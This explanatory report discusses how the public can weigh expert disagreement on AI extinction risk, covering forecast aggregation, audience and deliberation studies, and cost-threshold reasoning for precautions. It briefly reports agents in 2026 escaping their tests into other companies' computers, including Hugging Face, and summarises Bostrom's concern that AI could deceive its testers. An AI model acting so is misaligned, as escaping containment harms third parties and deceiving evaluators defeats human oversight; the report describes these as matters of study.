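The participants looked for questions whose answers, known before 2030, would narrow the gap of twenty percentage points. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap by only about one point, on average. The incidents of 2026 are relevant to this question but don't settle it. Agents broke out of their tests and into other companies' computers, but Kapoor and Narayanan point out that they were bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm.

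The institute chose only 22 people, and chose them because they disagreed, so the study can't show how common either view is. It does show that two months of serious discussion may not settle the matter, even among people used to changing their minds. A layperson who is still undecided after reading both sides hasn't necessarily missed something.

A layperson can also combine the two groups' estimates instead of choosing between them. Someone who thinks each group equally likely to be right can average the concerned group's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% to get about 10%. Someone who thinks the sceptics nine times as likely to be right gets 0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. That is about 18 times the sceptics' own figure, because the 10% chance that the concerned group is right contributes 2 of the 2.1 percentage points.

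This way of averaging gives a lot of influence to whoever names the highest number, so a random stranger who says "100%" should get a weight close to zero. The experts' weights also need to be justified, and Goldman's and Anderson's tests are useful for that even when they can't show which expert is right. Forecasters often use another method, which averages two odds by multiplying them and taking the square root. Odds of 1 to 4 and about 1 to 832 then combine to give about 1 to 58, or 1.7%. The simple average makes more sense for someone who thinks one group is right but doesn't know which, while the second method suits someone who thinks each group has noticed part of the truth.

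## What can members of the public judge once they have heard the arguments?

The experts and sceptics in that study spent two months considering the arguments and hardly changed their minds. Most people will give the subject only an evening, or a few minutes of reading. Several researchers have measured how such brief exposure affects people's opinions, but it's much harder to find out whether those opinions become more accurate.

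### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public book talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares spent 13 minutes summarizing the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, including that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

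Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or a comparably bad and permanent loss of human power, if companies develop it "largely unimpeded" by anyone outside the companies. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. The survey received 129 answers before the event and 113 after it, and 89 people answered both times.

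Of those 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer the second time, and six gave a lower one. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoint of each range, which makes the change look larger than it was.

| How much they already knew of the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
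|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing at all. Average confidence also rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest increase, 0.80, among those who had known only a little. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

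These people were far from representative of the public. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median answer was already 50% before Soares spoke, compared with 5% in the survey of AI researchers. Forty people filled in only the first form, and some of them may have left because they were unimpressed. There was also no control group, so nobody knows how many people would have changed their answer just from thinking again, or because they felt a higher number was expected.

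Soares was both the speaker and an author of the paper on how far the audience's views shifted. The paper acknowledges most of its weaknesses, and the counts are probably right, but it is generous in interpreting the rise in confidence as a sign that people were updating their beliefs on what they had heard. People also grow more confident after listening to a good speaker who is wrong. The paper's likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the upward shift means only that 29 moves up and six down would be very unlikely if each move were a coin toss, and it is not evidence of danger.

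All the groups started with about the same estimates, but the newcomers shifted more and left with higher estimates than the experts. If the newcomers shifted more only because the arguments were new to them, people who already knew the arguments well should have started with higher estimates than the newcomers. The effect of a first hearing may fade, or people who read further may also come across good objections. It's also possible that only the most worried newcomers came. The survey included ten experts and fifteen people who knew a little, which is too few to tell these explanations apart.

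### Shorter messages

Noah Wilson, who hopes to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave each of 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family, one of four short texts about catastrophic risks from AI. They spent about three minutes on it and then said how it had affected them. Of the 25 who read an article on superintelligence, 13 said they had become moderately or much more concerned, and 14 said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. Across all four texts, 79% reported more concern.

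This is weaker evidence than the Harvard survey, because Wilson didn't measure anyone's opinion beforehand and people are poor judges of how much a text has changed them. They can also guess what answer the researcher wants. One of the texts states that a large language model has the goal of maximizing a utility function, which is at best a disputed account of what training produces.

Effects are smaller in experiments with control groups. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of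 a point on a five-point scale. When measured on a ten-point scale, the effect could have been due to chance. People in every group remained more worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, so the experiments do not consistently support the complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from those harms.

Campaigners also test messages, but mostly to find out what makes people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. The method only ranks messages against one another, so even the lowest may still persuade people, and it doesn't test whether the messages are true. The paper recommends vivid stories of present harm, which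 use the availability heuristic, and says they are useful however common the harm really is. That may be good advice for a campaign, but readers who want an accurate view should be wary of such stories.

A pollster arrived at a similar approach the following summer. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservatives and liberals in July and August. The most effective story in favour of safety rules began with present problems such as jobs and data centres, went on to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophe. Listeners who agree with the first part may keep agreeing to the end, even though a data centre's excessive water use is no evidence that a superintelligence would escape control. The break-in is at least some evidence of that.

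### Four days instead of an hour

Citizens' assemblies give people more time and more than one speaker. The organisers of one in French-speaking Switzerland wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. They got 734 replies, 177 of them from people willing and able to give up four days, and drew 40 participants from those 177 by a weighted lottery. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that, over two weekends in November 2025, the participants heard from researchers and two members of parliament, argued in small groups, and agreed on 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

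In the survey before the assembly, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. Yet none of the five issues the assembly chose was about losing control of AI, although in its opening statement the assembly called AI a "good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on the decisions AI can make by itself. Participants said they viewed AI more favourably when they left than when they arrived.

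An hour with Soares made people more afraid, while four days at a university's AI centre made people like AI better. The two results don't strictly conflict, because someone can think more highly of present AI and still fear superintelligence. The Swiss participants rated the organisers as very neutral, but the main introductory speaker came from the AI centre, and no speaker was there to argue, as Soares did, that AI could kill everyone. Which way people's views shift probably depends a good deal on who is invited to speak.

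A deliberative poll, which asks people's opinions before and after they study and discuss balanced materials, can reduce this problem by also surveying a comparison group. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025, in which 202 people from across the United States deliberated and 273 others served as controls. It covered algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical care. The lab's *People Shaping AI* describes an industry-wide forum on AI agents that it ran with companies including Microsoft and Meta, but neither project was about superintelligence.

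*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that even a perfect deliberative poll shows only what the public would think if everyone had the chance to study the question, which may be quite different from what voters actually think. Participants also choose among options that the organisers have written.

### Persuaded or better informed?

None of these studies can show that anyone's view became more accurate, because none compared people's answers with the truth. Khan and colleagues could count how often the judges in their debate experiment chose the right answer because the story contained it, but nobody can look up the answer to Kestin and Soares's question. If Soares would have changed his audience's views just as much in a world where AI was harmless, then by Bayes' rule the change is no evidence that AI is dangerous. The same reasoning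 applies to whether the Swiss assembly's views are evidence that AI is safe.

*Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018) describes two views that can't both be right about the same system. Bostrom worries that an AI system would learn to deceive its testers before they noticed that it was unsafe. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects it to reveal that it is unsafe while it is still too weak to deceive anyone. A good speaker could persuade an audience of either view, so the view that persuades them might still be wrong.

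A wrong idea is also hard to remove. The same paper describes experiments in which people read that volatile chemicals had caused a fire and then learned that there hadn't been any chemicals. They accepted the correction but still blamed the chemicals when they retold the story. A layperson who hears one side first may likewise keep using its claims after learning that they are false.

Researchers could test the accuracy of people's judgments, though it would take more than a simple survey. They would first assign people at random to hear the case for danger, the case against it, both cases, or a talk on something else. *The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on attitudes to science funding, offers a good model for the comparison groups. One group used an AI tool to write about how funding cuts might affect them personally. A second used the same tool to write about something irrelevant,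 such as meeting a celebrity. A third didn't use the tool but read a moving story about a girl whose cancer was cured, which hinted at the answer the researchers might want.

Afterwards, everyone would answer questions whose answers can be checked. Some could be about facts, such as what an AI system did in a particular safety test. Others could be forecasts for the coming year, scored by squared error. The forecasts should include plenty of events whose likelihood an alarmed person would overestimate, because otherwise a talk could improve people's scores just by alarming them. Suppose a talk makes people say 70% instead of 50% for each of twenty alarming events. Their average score would worsen from 0.25 to 0.29 if ten of the events happened, but improve to 0.21 if fourteen did, even though they had learned nothing about which events to expect.

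It would also help to give some people a version of the talk with a serious flaw in its reasoning. If the flawed version changed people's views as much as the sound one, the quality of the argument wasn't responsible for the change. The researchers should also repeat all the questions six months later. A very good result would show that the talk had taught people something, but it would leave the question of extinction open, because people who forecast the next year well have so far shown no particular agreement about the long-term danger.

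### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L. If the probability of the loss without the precaution is *p*, then on average the precaution saves *p* × L. It is worth taking when

*p* × L > C, or in other words *p* > C/L.

If the precaution means giving up 1% of what is at stake, it is worth taking only for people who think the danger is more than 1% likely.

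Few precautions work perfectly. If one removes only a fraction *e* of the danger, the threshold rises to C/(*e* × L).

| Cost, as a share of what is at stake | Threshold if it removes all the danger | Half the danger | A tenth of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | Never worth it |

The rule makes the Harvard result look less important. Soares moved his audience from 50% to 70%, but people at either figure should make the same decision about every precaution in the table. For most practical purposes that shift hardly matters, though a shift from 0.1% to 5% would matter a great deal.

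Comparing the risk with what a precaution would sacrifice also shows where the expert dispute matters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the median estimate of the risk was 0.12% among sceptics and 20% among the concerned group. Both groups should accept a fully effective precaution that sacrifices 0.1% of what is at stake and reject one that sacrifices 30%. They need to argue only about the precautions in between, but these probably include most of the ones governments are now debating.

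The philosopher Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the larger the possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people take it seriously. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA didn't need an exact probability to justify postponing the launch, because a short delay would have mattered very little compared with seven lives. For AI, Price suggests using commercial flying's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights as a crude guide to the most risk anyone should accept. That seems too hasty, because the rate reflects what airlines have achieved, while the amount of risk worth accepting depends on what people would have to give up to reduce it. If making AI that safe meant giving up every medicine it could discover, many people would reasonably accept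 more risk.

The probability *p* and the fraction *e* are mostly matters for experts, insofar as anyone can estimate them. Engineers and economists can also work out part of the cost *C* and the loss *L*, such as how many years a limit on AI training would delay a new cancer drug. But no training makes someone an authority on how much those years matter compared with a small reduction in the chance that everyone dies. Members of the public would bear both the cost and the loss, so they have as much standing to weigh them as experts do.

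For example, suppose a precaution would delay new medicines and so lead to 8 million deaths, while a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. The threshold is then 0.1%. Someone who also counts people not yet born, and expects a hundred times as many of them, gets a threshold of about 0.001%. This disagreement is about ethics, and a machine-learning professor is no better qualified than anyone else to settle it. The same is true of fairness. The rule adds up losses regardless of who bears them, but a voter may object if patients are harmed by a precaution that mainly protects people who are young and healthy. The rule also treats the certain loss of one life as equal to a 1% chance of losing a hundred, but many people would give up more to avoid the larger disaster.

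*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) divides the work in much the same way. Assemblies are well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will bear for it, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical failure, which takes speed and specialist knowledge. Officials have to act quickly in an emergency, but an assembly could decide in advance what they may do and review afterwards whether they kept to it. The Swiss participants made a judgement about values, which engineering expertise couldn't have settled for them, when they said they didn't want a world that uses AI for everything.

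Polls give only a rough idea of how people weigh C against L. In Anthropic's (2026) survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, published in June, 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI. Asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 44% included putting safety ahead of growth in their top three choices, but only 27% included slowing development down. Respondents weren't asked how many years they would wait for a cure in exchange for a given amount of safety, a question that would be harder to answer but much more useful.

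### Can governments use a probability nobody trusts?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the first step of the rule, arguing in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that no one has a sound way to estimate *p*. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers, but there are no records of events similar to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk of asteroid impacts larger than any observed, because physics connects the frequency of small impacts with that of large ones. There is no such theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts, a quarter of whom said 12% or more, and 0.38% among superforecasters.

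A forecaster's good record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster overestimates the risk of rare disasters, sometimes enormously. Yet if the two answered different questions and were scored by squared error, it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably which was better. If they answered the same questions, it would take roughly 80,000, still far more than a person could answer.

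Their last objection is about legitimacy. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a reason, and that "some forecasters feel that it's 5%" is a weak one. They want governments to reject limits on AI development and choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

The usual reply is that doing nothing also assumes a probability. A government that turns down a fully effective precaution costing 1% of what is at stake is acting as if the risk were below 1%. Price makes this point about risk management in general, where people have to choose even though the probabilities are often rough and contested. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, adds in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, though a vaguer one. AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* likewise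 rejects the idea that governments can label some risks speculative and give them lower priority.

Numbers also make it possible to catch inconsistent beliefs, as Hickman's example unintentionally shows. She imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%. If the attack happened, this person would raise the risk to one in a thousand. But a 1% chance of raising it that far means the risk should already be at least one in 100,000, ten times the person's starting estimate. Nobody could have caught this mistake if the person had said only "extremely unlikely" and "a bit more worried".

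Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a number has no authority just because it is a number, and their demand for public reasons is fair. Their advice also fits the rule, because a policy that does more good than harm whether or not the danger is real has a threshold of zero or below, so nobody needs to estimate *p*. Better computer security at AI companies is probably an example, since it would also keep out ordinary thieves.

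Their rejection of limits on AI development is harder to defend on the same grounds. They write that such limits are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, meaning that *e* is negative. If so, no probability of disaster could justify the limits. But this prediction, like the ones they criticize, is about a situation that has never occurred, and no records or theory support it. One of their readers made a similar objection, asking why governments facing this uncertainty shouldn't also prefer policies that do well if the risk is high.

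Another reader found a problem that affects both sides. Applying the rule requires the probability of disaster without the precaution, but it isn't clear what "without" means, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. Kestin and Soares tried to say what to leave out with the phrase "largely unimpeded", but it is vague. A citizen who asks an expert for a probability should therefore also ask what the expert assumes companies and governments will do.
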